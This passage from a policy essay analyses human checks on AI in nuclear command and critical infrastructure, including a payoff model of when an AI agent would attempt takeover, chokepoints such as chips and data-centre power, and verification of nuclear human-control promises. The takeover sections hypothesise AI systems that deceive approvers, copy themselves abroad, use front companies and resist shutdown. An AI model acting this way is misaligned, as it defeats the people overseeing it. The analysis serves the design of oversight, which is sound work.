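| Training in how AI works and fails | Competence | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but nobody has isolated the effect of the training |
| Making people check advice for themselves | Independent information | Among the most effective design measures in a 2025 research review cited by Kahn and colleagues |
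| Showing options side by side | Competence | Tested on the public, with mixed results |
| Independent sensors | Independent information | Used in missile warning, without a controlled test of the effect on judgement |
| Several AI systems with different training data | Independent information | Proposed, apparently untested |
| Compulsory delay | Time | Apparently untested for military decisions |
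| An adviser who must argue against the recommendation | Freedom to refuse | Apparently untested for military decisions with AI |

In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) proposes using several differently trained algorithms and wants warning systems to keep working if the AI fails. To avoid a common-mode failure, the algorithms would have to learn from substantially different data, not from the same simulated attacks. Asking one model the same question five times is an even weaker check, because it exposes unstable advice but not a mistake the model makes every time.

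Delay does little harm when the target is a building. The school in Minab had been visible in satellite images for years, and one more day could have given somebody time to look at a recent picture. Delay is not an option under launch on warning, or for a ship under missile attack.

An adviser whose role is to dissent also needs protection. Officers in that role will stop objecting if their commander blames them for every correct recommendation they delay and never thanks them for catching a wrong one. They also need access to evidence that the machine did not select, or they can only argue about its summary.

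Militaries could measure this by slipping false recommendations into exercises and counting how many the approvers reject. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. The exercise would have to include correct recommendations too, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It should also include cases like Minab, in which the machine flags no problem and the approver has to find it alone.

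## Which chokepoints give humans leverage over an AI system?

An approver with enough time and independent information can catch a machine's mistakes. Her job is harder if the machine is an AI system with its own aims, because it may have a reason to bypass her. The strength of that reason depends on what the system gets by obeying, what it could gain by taking control, and how likely it would be to succeed.

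Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI system that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, is less threatening than an all-powerful one. It is less likely to win, and so it has less to gain from fighting instead of cooperating.

### Comply or take over

Suppose an AI agent values complying at C, a successful takeover at T and a failed one at F. "Takeover" here means any attempt to escape human control permanently, with or without violence. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, it is worth pT + (1 − p)F on average. The agent does better by trying when this is more than C, which is the same as

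p > (C − F) ÷ (T − F)

The numbers in this example are invented. Let the value to an agent of a successful takeover, T, be 1 and the value of a failed one, F, be 0. The agent then does better by attempting takeover whenever its probability of success, p, is greater than the value of complying, C. An agent with modest goals, such as high marks for its work, might get nearly everything it wants by complying, so its C is 0.9. An agent that wants most of the planet's resources gets much less by complying, so its C is 0.3. If humans control no step that takeover requires and p is 0.95, both agents do better by attempting it.

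Now suppose a takeover has to get past three people. One must approve a large payment, a second must connect a data centre to the grid, and a third must release a shipment of chips. The agent has a 50% chance of deceiving or bypassing each one. If these chances are independent, p falls to 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.12.

The three people may not fail independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a common-mode failure, in which a single weakness lets the agent past all three. Then p is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 0.37.

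| Human-held steps | Chance of success | Modest agent (C = 0.9) | Ambitious agent (C = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | Tries to take over | Tries to take over |
| Three, independent | 0.12 | Complies | Complies |
| Three, with a 30% chance of common-mode failure | 0.37 | Complies | Tries to take over |

In this example, adding more steps would do little about the ambitious agent. With a 30% chance of common-mode failure, p can never fall below 0.285, however many people have to approve, and bringing it just under 0.3 would take six steps. Making the steps different enough from each other to cut that chance to 20% would bring p down to 0.285 with only three steps, which is lower than any number of extra approvals could bring it at 30%.

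Three approvers in separate institutions may look independent but still share a weakness, such as relying on briefings from the same AI model or logging in through the same identity service. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how the people and units in an army could lose their independence from one another. Officers and soldiers can question, delay or refuse an order, so a corrupt order does not automatically spread through the whole force. Machines that always obey would pass it on. As these machines replace people, fewer points control a decisive share of the force, and an attacker needs to capture only one or two of them.

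The same thing could happen in a bank or a control room. A clerk who calls the customer about an odd payment provides a separate check. If an AI agent replaces her and the same model also prepares the payment, a single error or deception could compromise both the payment and the check.

### Giving the agent something to lose

Human-held steps cannot deter an agent that has nothing to lose. If its developers would shut it down or retrain it as soon as they discovered its goals, complying may be worth no more to it than a failed takeover. If so, C equals F, and even a tiny chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. The three approvers would still make the attempt more likely to fail.

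One response is to pay AI systems for cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests combining payment with training that makes each extra dollar worth less to the system than the one before. In its main example, wealth of w dollars has a value of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

By this formula, $400 is worth 0.98, and no amount is worth more than 1. Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. It would rather comply for about $394, which people could pay at roughly 10 cents a day, than attempt a takeover. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the promise.

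Chokepoints make it easier to pay an AI to comply. If the three independent approvers cut its chance of takeover to 12%, an AI that sees a 51% chance of being paid as promised would comply for about $27. If the approvers shared a weakness, it would want about $128. If its chance of takeover were 95%, no payment would be enough, because the AI would be more confident of winning than of being paid.

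*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes a related proposal: give AI systems things they want that are easy to provide, such as a high score, as long as developers don't catch them undermining control. Redwood says this could fail if the system also has goals that are hard to satisfy, is very confident of taking over, or doesn't believe the developers. Satisfying its simpler wants could even leave its more ambitious ones to determine its behaviour.

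Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concentrates on AI systems with at most about a 1% chance of success. The three approvers in the example leave a chance of about 12%. They could still be useful, because limiting an AI system's chance of success gives developers more time to make deals with it, but the deals would have to be more generous.

### What the model leaves out

The simple model leaves out time. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns a reward in every period until people shut it down. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 1% per period, and the agent values a reward in the next period at 99% of the same reward now. Complying is then worth about 50 periods of reward, and an immediate takeover is worth 99, minus any losses from the fight. An agent that values the next period's reward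 at only 90% would get about 9.2 from complying and at most 9 from taking over, so it would comply.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but chokepoints mainly affect whether it does. If a failed takeover leaves the far-sighted agent with nothing, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 51%, even when fighting has no other downside. That threshold applies when people shut the agent down in 1% of periods, and it falls to 17% when they do so in 5%. People therefore lose leverage if they use the off switch at random or out of nervousness, because the agent has to believe that complying will keep it running.

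An agent may also comply for now and wait for a better opportunity, for example if its chance of a successful takeover is 0.12 today and it expects 0.6 next year. People would then learn very little from its good behaviour about how well their safeguards work. It could also misjudge its chances and attempt a takeover that was bound to fail. Several AI systems might cooperate, or one might gain influence gradually without ever attempting anything that looks like a takeover.

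Nobody knows the real values of C, T, F or p for any AI system. The model helps show which changes matter, such as reducing shared weaknesses, but it can't measure how safe a particular arrangement is.

### Denying a capability and holding a need

A bank has leverage over a cashier because it pays his salary. Withholding the vault code denies him a dangerous capability, but if he has no interest in robbing the vault, it won't make him work harder or tell the truth.

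Reserving nuclear launch for humans blocks any plan that needs a nuclear weapon. It gives humans no leverage over an AI system whose goal is to get more computers or avoid being retrained, because a president's refusal to launch doesn't hinder either goal.

Controlling something the system needs can give people more leverage, because it can make even a successful takeover less valuable to the system. Suppose that after winning, the ambitious agent could run only half of its data centres without human help, so that T falls from 1 to 0.5. The agent would then gain from attempting a takeover only if p were above 0.6, and it would comply even with the common-mode weakness. This works only if people can still withhold their help after the takeover, so a power station that the agent has captured and can run by itself gives them no leverage.

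Governments face a similar choice when they use trade as a weapon. In *How to Fight an Economic War* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Fishman distinguishes measures that weaken a rival by denying it technology from measures that coerce it into changing its conduct. These can require opposite policies. He argues that to deter China from invading Taiwan, the United States should let China become more dependent on American technology and keep the threat of a cut-off in reserve, but that to make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut off the technology now. Some American officials want tighter controls on AI chips to slow China down, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has spoken of getting China "addicted" to American chips.

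The owner of the building firm has the same choice on a small scale. If she never lets her AI agent spend money, it can't waste or steal any, but she has no budget to take away if it misbehaves. If she gives it a budget she can cancel, the agent has something to lose but can also do more damage. For a very dangerous capability like nuclear launch, denying access is clearly better. For ordinary resources like money and computing time, a revocable allowance may work better, as long as she can actually revoke it.

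### What happened when states used SWIFT

The best evidence on how chokepoints work comes from conflicts between states. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why global networks tend to have a few hubs. A bank wants to join the network that most other banks already use, so each new member makes the largest network more attractive. SWIFT, which carries payment messages, had about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977 and served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

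A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. SWIFT found the subpoenas hard to resist, partly because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia.

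In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, prohibited SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks. Iran's main banks, including its central bank, lost access, and lifting the ban became one of Iran's priorities in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. The ban was clearly powerful, but Iran was also under an oil embargo at the time, so nobody can say how much of its willingness to negotiate came from the SWIFT ban alone.

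The United States threatened to use the same measure in 2018, after leaving the nuclear agreement. This time the European Union objected, and in August Germany's foreign minister raised the idea of European payment channels less exposed to American pressure. SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions anyway.

Russia had more warning than Iran and began building its own messaging system in 2014, when the first Western sanctions over Crimea made a SWIFT cut-off look possible. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks but left Gazprombank connected, because European countries were paying for Russian gas through it. The exclusion made foreign trade harder for Russia but did not end the war.

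China also prepared, although nobody had cut it off. According to Fishman, the 2014 sanctions on Russia prompted Beijing to launch a payment system, CIPS, the following year. About 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part. CIPS can't match SWIFT in normal times, but China could expand it quickly in a crisis.

An AI system could prepare in the same way without being cut off first, since it can read about Iran and Russia. If people repeat a threat for years, the system has time to open other accounts or copy itself elsewhere. Similarly, Fishman advises against tightening sanctions step by step because the target adapts after each step. Following that advice with an AI system has a drawback. People will often have only ambiguous signs of trouble, and a small, early restriction is a much better response to those than a complete shutdown.

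Watching a hub may remain useful for longer than threatening to close it. If a bank or cloud company sees an AI agent open several new accounts, it can ask why without cutting off the agent's access. Secrecy helps, as it did with the Treasury's programme, because an AI system can't easily avoid the transactions people watch if it doesn't know which ones they are.

Farrell and Newman also found that a country needs suitable institutions to use its control of a hub. The United States could collect information from the internet companies on its territory, but it had few legal means to make them cut other countries off. Similarly, an electricity company may be physically able to disconnect a data centre but have no authority to do so when an AI system there misbehaves. The Texas law on large customers, for example, covers grid emergencies.

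### Four tests

Fishman argues that a true chokepoint needs a near-monopoly, no short-term substitutes, and a way to hurt the target much more than oneself. At the start of 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, so masks were not a chokepoint. Rare earths are a better example. China earned about $3.4 billion in 2024 from exporting them and the magnets made from them, while a 30% loss of the American supply of neodymium alone could cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

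An AI system may be unusually good at impersonating people and breaking into computers. States already evade sanctions through smuggling and front companies, and a capable AI system might do this faster and in more places at once. Control over a step therefore gives people leverage only if the AI system needs what that step controls, cannot replace it, and cannot get it by deception or theft. People must also be able to withhold it in time and tolerate the consequences of doing so.

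| Step | Does the AI system need it? | Can it find a substitute? | Could it use deception or theft? | Can people afford to withhold it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Hardly ever | Yes, most aims have other means | Yes, with a false warning or a forged order | Yes, refusing costs almost nothing unless an attack is real |
| Release of other weapons | Only to use force | Yes, armed groups can buy drones | Yes, with false target data | Usually in peacetime, less easily in war |
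| Dispatch of power | It needs electricity, not control of the grid | Partly, with generators on site | Yes, with false data or a break-in | Not across a whole grid, because everyone needs power |
| Settlement | Yes, if it has to buy things | Partly, with stablecoins or human helpers | Yes, with stolen credentials | Yes for one account, no for the whole system |
| New AI chips | Yes, to grow | With difficulty now, more easily later | Yes, by smuggling or renting through a front company | Yes, but the effect takes months or years |
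| Power to a data centre | Yes, all the time | Yes, if it has generators or copies elsewhere | Possibly, by deceiving staff or taking over the controls | Yes, if essential services can manage without it |

Chips and power to data centres are the most promising chokepoints because current AI systems cannot run without either, but none of the chokepoints considered here passes every test. Nuclear launch most clearly fails the test of need, and the release of other weapons matters only to a system that plans to use force.

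People have more leverage over an AI system if they can disconnect a single site or freeze a single account than if they only keep control of grid dispatch and bank settlement. The system needs electricity and perhaps money, but it can get both without deciding which power plants run or how banks settle payments. To cut off its money, people would have to find all its accounts, including those in the names of companies and human helpers.

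AI systems should also be kept from controlling power dispatch and payment settlement because this control could give them leverage over people. Iran is far weaker than the United States, but in 2026 it disrupted the Strait of Hormuz by attacking a few ships with cheap drones and missiles. Energy prices soared, and according to Fishman, Washington had to change its war aims. An AI system that could black out a city or stop wages from arriving would have similar leverage. Reserving those decisions for humans prevents this, though it gives people little leverage over the AI system.

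### Chips and electricity

The market for AI chips is concentrated enough to be a chokepoint. Fishman puts Nvidia's share at more than 85%. Renting computers instead of buying them still means relying on a few suppliers, because four American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) hold over 70% of the world cloud market. These firms could in principle refuse to supply an AI system or anybody acting for it.

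A seller loses its leverage over chips once it delivers them. Refusing to sell more would slow an AI system's growth, but the chips it already uses would keep running. Control over chip sales therefore gives people leverage over what a system may become in a few years, but almost none over what it does now.

The leverage will probably also shrink. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which discusses how states might deter each other from building very advanced AI, predicts that better hardware and algorithms will make any such arrangement temporary. If, for example, the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that needs 80,000 chips today would need 10,000 in three years, which would be much easier to smuggle or rent unnoticed. The most advanced systems might still need enormous numbers of chips, so controls could continue to limit them after they had stopped limiting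 systems with today's abilities.

Cutting off electricity works much faster, because a chip stops as soon as it loses power. It is the only item in the table that people could use against a system that was already misbehaving and had more computers than it should. But a data centre may have backup generators, so the person cutting the power needs control of those too. A trained model is also a set of files that can be copied. If it has copied itself to another country, cutting the power in Texas stops only the copy there and alerts the others.

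The harm a shutdown would do to people could be a greater obstacle. When the United States announced a 25% tariff on Canadian imports, it had leverage because Canada sends it more than 75% of its exports. But American refineries and power grids rely on Canadian energy, so Washington exempted most of the imports. If hospitals, banks and the grid itself come to rely on the AI systems in a data centre, nobody will want to switch the data centre off, and an AI system that understood this might not take the threat seriously. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about organisations that have paid so much for an AI system that they are reluctant to replace it, even when their goals change.

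People can prepare so that they could tolerate shutting an AI system down. Essential services could keep a second AI system from another developer, or staff who still know how to work without one, and practise switching over. Engineers could make sure that no software in the building can control the circuit breaker, so that only someone standing next to it can restore power.

Permission could also expire. A data centre might lose power, or its chips might stop working, unless two people renewed their approval every week. An AI system that wanted to keep running would then need their active help, and it would gain nothing by delaying their decision. The two people might start to renew out of habit, as someone approving 288 dispatch solutions a day might, but a weekly decision at least leaves time to look at what the system has been doing.

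Quick cut-offs can also cause harm. Chin and colleagues describe how people who feel they have lost control may overreact and cause a worse loss. In their example, a government replaces faulty AI surveillance on its border with troops, and the neighbouring country sees this as a threat. An operator who shut down every data centre in a region because of one strange message could do more harm than the AI system would have done. Small, reversible cuts are safer when there is time for them.

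### If people are no longer needed

The argument so far assumes that people will keep the ability to withhold things. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose it without any AI system rebelling. They think economies and states serve people fairly well at present partly because neither can function without human work. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Companies have to attract workers and customers, and governments have to keep taxpayers reasonably content.

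AI could weaken all of these ties. If machines do the work, a strike no longer stops production, and people without wages have less to spend. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. As companies that use AI grow richer, they would have more influence over politics and culture, making the change harder to resist.

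If this is right, a rule that reserves a decision for humans is a fragile source of leverage. In the past, employers needed workers because no machine could do the job, not because a law required them. An approval that only the law requires lasts only as long as the law, and the richest companies may have the most to gain from its repeal. The payoff model would not capture this, because an AI system could comply with every instruction from its owner while the owner stopped needing anyone else.

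*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose power. It is reasonable to question that assumption, because mass unemployment or a serious accident might lead voters to slow AI down while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the same economic pressures also act on elections and public opinion. Who is right probably depends on timing, since voters have a better chance of reacting if they lose their jobs before they lose their political influence.

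People can also have power without being needed for work. Pensioners own property and vote in large numbers, and many governments treat them very well. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably on investments or state payments, but expect those people to control a shrinking share of the economy. The comparison with pensioners is also weaker than it looks, because pensioners rely on workers, police and soldiers who are people too, and who often have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

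Competition wears down some rules faster than others, which matters when choosing which decisions to reserve for humans. Requiring a person to approve every hiring decision or small payment burdens a company daily, so the company always has a reason to lobby against the rule. A breaker that only a person can operate imposes almost no burden until somebody uses it. Rules about rare decisions should therefore last longer than rules about routine ones. Cutting power to a data centre is a rare decision, and control over it gives people real leverage.

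A switch that could turn off every large data centre would give leverage to very few people. Most of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose belongs to millions of workers, customers and voters, and the switch would not return it to them. The small group of officials who controlled it would have considerable power over AI systems and over everyone whose income had come to depend on those systems.

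## Can rival states check and keep such promises?

A government that keeps launch decisions for its own officials is not much safer if a rival has secretly handed its launch decisions to a machine. The government would want to know whether it could detect a rival breaking such a promise, and how it could respond.

### The legal force of each promise

Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches weapons by itself, but their promises so far fall short of a formal commitment to renounce one, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

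| Form | Example | Legally binding? | What a rival can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit readout | Biden and Xi in Lima, 2024 | No | Complain, or drop its own promise |
| Policy statement | The American report of May 2026 | Rarely | Complain, or drop its own promise |
| General Assembly resolution | Resolution 80/23 | No | Criticise the state at the UN |
| Treaty | New START, until February 2026 | Yes | Suspend or end the treaty, take countermeasures, or go to court if both states accept the court's authority |

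A readout is one government's summary of a meeting, but the American and Chinese readouts after Lima matched. Lin quotes a Chinese version in which both presidents stressed human control, "instead of AI", over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A signed record, however, can be legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar as a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one.

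A policy statement can occasionally bind the government that makes it. In 1974 the same court held France to its public announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it found that France had meant to be bound by them. The promises of human control would probably not meet that standard, because governments present them as current policy. The United States reworded its own in 2026 simply by publishing a new report.

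The General Assembly can only recommend, so a state that ignores resolution 80/23 breaks no law. A resolution can eventually help create customary law, but only if states follow it because they believe they are legally obliged to, and no nuclear-armed state voted for this one.

A treaty creates a legal duty, but the states that signed it must still enforce it themselves. In 2019 the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles after concluding that Russia had deployed such a missile. The ban ended without resolving the alleged violation. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

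A treaty on human control might therefore be nearly as easy to break as a readout, but it would be harder to misunderstand because negotiators would have to define their terms. They would usually also set up a body where either side could raise suspicions, and require states to give notice before leaving.

Such a treaty would be very hard to get. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to vote for it. Perry World House also doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work with three large nuclear powers instead of two. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unlikely in the short term, as Yang reported in the South China Morning Post.

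### Why nobody can count software

Inspectors could check compliance with New START by counting warheads. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. American inspectors could arrive at a Russian missile base at short notice, choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design. Between visits, each side monitored the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Cheating on a scale that mattered would have taken years and left large objects visible.

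Lin argues that none of this works for AI, because satellites can't detect a program the way they can a silo. An inspector at the computer would have to see the code it is running to know what it does, and a cheating government could disguise the code's purpose fairly easily. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with very intrusive inspections.

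No government is likely to allow such inspections anyway, because the code that handles launch orders could show a rival how to block or forge them. Inspectors can count warheads that are kept under covers, but nobody has a comparable way to confirm that software leaves the decision to a person without revealing the software's weak points.

A cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from a program, could help a little. An inspector who recorded the number one year and recalculated it the next would know whether anyone had changed the program, without learning what was in it. But the inspector could not tell from the number what the program did, or whether a second computer was connected to the same missiles.

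A compliant system can also be made non-compliant very quickly. If a program recommends a response and waits for an officer to confirm it, an engineer might remove the wait by changing one line of code. A 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia had a similar weakness. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries, which mostly meant changing target data in computers. Neither side could check that the other had done so, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes.

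Perry World House thinks people exaggerate the problem of rapid change. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover systems that will take years to settle. Much military AI also comes from companies whose testing practices are partly public, which negotiators could refer to without exposing a secret programme. This is a good answer to the worry that new inventions will overtake an agreement, but it does not address updates to systems that militaries have already installed.

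Lin's conclusion seems right for software but too broad for the whole decision chain. Inspectors visited missile bases for decades, and they could confirm that a launch centre still has two officers, two keys and a switch that no computer can turn. They could not rule out another way to launch the missiles, such as the Russian command posts that can reportedly fire them without the silo crews. But a government would have to build and maintain that alternative, and some of the people involved might reveal it.

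### Keeping a promise that nobody checks

States have sometimes kept important promises without inspection. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without signing a treaty on this. Russia probably did not do everything it had announced and never fully accounted for what it kept, but on the whole the arrangement worked.

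It worked because both leaders wanted the result anyway. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and a thief or a rebel commander could have taken small warheads stored across its republics.

The treaty banning biological weapons, in force since 1975, also has no inspections, and its early record is much worse. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Yeltsin admitted this in 1992.

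The two cases differ in what a government stood to gain by cheating. A state has a reason to break its promise if

gain from breaking it > chance of discovery × cost of discovery

Suppose a state would lose 100 points if it were caught breaking its promise (the numbers here are invented). If good inspections gave a 60% chance of catching it, cheating would be worthwhile only if the state gained more than 60 points. With no inspections and a 5% chance, a gain of 6 points would be enough. But if breaking the promise would hurt the state even when nobody found out, the gain is below zero and inspections hardly matter.

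Lin expects no reliable agreement against using AI to find a rival's missile submarines, because a country that does so gains an advantage over that rival. But he says a country that puts unreliable AI into its own launch system endangers itself, and can remove that danger by not doing so, whatever its rivals do. He would start with uses of AI such as predicting which missile parts will fail, where mistakes do little harm, companies already have experience, and people can compare the output with a known right answer.

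States may keep the promise without verification if automating a launch mostly endangers the country that does it. But some governments and strategists have seen advantages in automation.

### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was designed to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. It went on duty in 1985, according to Beudot in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

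According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), once somebody had switched Perimeter on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Beudot describes three duty officers, and command missiles that would fly high over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could then fire even if their crews were dead.

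Accounts disagree about how much of this was automatic. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) reports that interviews with former Soviet officials raised the possibility that Perimeter needed no human approval. But some officials doubted its reliability, and others questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. RAND, an American research organisation, describes an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description fits both a fully automatic system and one in which an officer in a bunker makes the decision. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders know little about its present form.

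A system like Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, could comply with a promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons if an officer made the final choice. But he would be in a poor position to decide, knowing only the sensor readings and that he had lost contact with Moscow. RAND treats a false indication from Dead Hand as one of three main ways a nuclear war could start by accident.

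Perimeter may also have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. A leader who trusts such a system does not have to launch on warning, because his country will still retaliate if he waits and the attack is real.

The secrecy around the system is a bad sign for verification. According to Smith, Bruce Blair made the first details public in 1993, about eight years after the system went on duty and after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

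In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American version in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. They wrote that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz). They worried mainly that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could destroy the American command network before a president could respond. Their proposal nearly contradicts Lin's remark that nobody serious wants a computer to make the launch decision.

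Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated the argument, while the Biden and Trump administrations have promised to keep a human in the loop. Submarines weaken the case for a dead hand because they are likely to survive a first strike. They would still need an order to launch, so the United States also has to protect the people and radios that could send one. Spending money on that protection seems much safer than spending it on a dead hand.

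### Are automated threats more believable?

A government might also automate a launch to make its threats more frightening. When two countries can destroy each other, a nuclear threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine might gain a similar advantage, because the machine would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences.

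Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read that he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one version of this threat, Putin would order the launch himself, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. MPs read both versions, while members of the public read only one.

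Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support crossing it. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin would carry out himself.

| Sample | Was the automated threat more believable? | Did it make people readier to back down? | Did they expect more accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
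| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No, 39.1% against 38.5% | Yes, support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The first study made it easiest to find an effect, because participants read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left that sentence out of the later studies, since a real system might have an override.

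Making the threat explicit had a larger effect on the public than automating it. After the vague warning, 35% of participants in the first study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they made the British public more willing to raise defence spending. Automation did not clearly add to that willingness.

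The result for MPs matters most, because they are closer to the people who would decide, but it is rather weak. Nine points in a sample of 117 is a shift of about ten MPs, and the MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought an automated threat would be a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

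The study came out in a journal in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*. In their August summary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This fairly describes the first study, but each of the other two found only one of these effects.

Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on, information that a real government might not have. In practice, a rival could not easily tell whether Putin had given up control or kept a hidden override, for the same reasons that it could not verify a promise not to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could make the threat less effective.

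A government that automated its launch system to frighten its rivals would have to announce it, so they would not need inspectors to discover the breach. Secret automation makes sense only for other purposes, such as guaranteeing retaliation or saving time.

### Do leaders want to give up control?

Leaders have a strong reason of their own to keep the launch decision. A machine that fired by mistake would probably bring nuclear retaliation on their country, and they would have no chance to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of losing control could put leaders off automated systems. On this view, the promise is partly self-enforcing, because a state that broke it would lose more than it gained even if nobody found out.

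The argument is weaker for a dictator who distrusts his generals. He may fear that they will refuse an order or overthrow him, so a machine that only he controls could seem safer. It is also weaker for a leader who expects to die in the first attack, since he loses no control by arranging what happens after his death. Perimeter was for the second case, and even then the Soviet leadership seems to have wanted officers in the bunker.

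The argument also covers only the authorise stage. A president gives up no obvious power when software filters radar data or drafts his options, and the software could save him several minutes. Self-interest therefore gives leaders much less reason to keep the broader American, British and French promises about informing a decision. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China had converged on human control over the decision, while both showed signs of putting AI deeper into nuclear systems. So verification would be most useful for the promises about warning and advice, which depend on software and are the hardest to inspect.

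### Proposals for the next steps

Governments that cannot inspect each other's software can still try to avoid misunderstanding it. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) describes the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they are voluntary and have no verification or enforcement.

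Even agreeing on definitions is difficult, and experts have worked on it for years. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. According to Brookings (2025), participants soon noticed that they lacked shared definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese experts responded by each writing their own list of terms. The two lists help each side understand the other, but they do not provide common definitions. The dialogue had more success with the principle of human control over nuclear launch, which its members agreed on before Biden and Xi endorsed it.

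Two participants in the dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published further proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). To prevent that, the definition would need to be concrete, perhaps requiring that an officer assessing a warning can see sensor data that the AI did not select.

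Officials could also tell each other which functions in nuclear command will always stay with people. Exchanging lists of these functions would show where they mean different things by "control". CNAS (2026), another American think tank, urged Trump in May to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could discuss such details.

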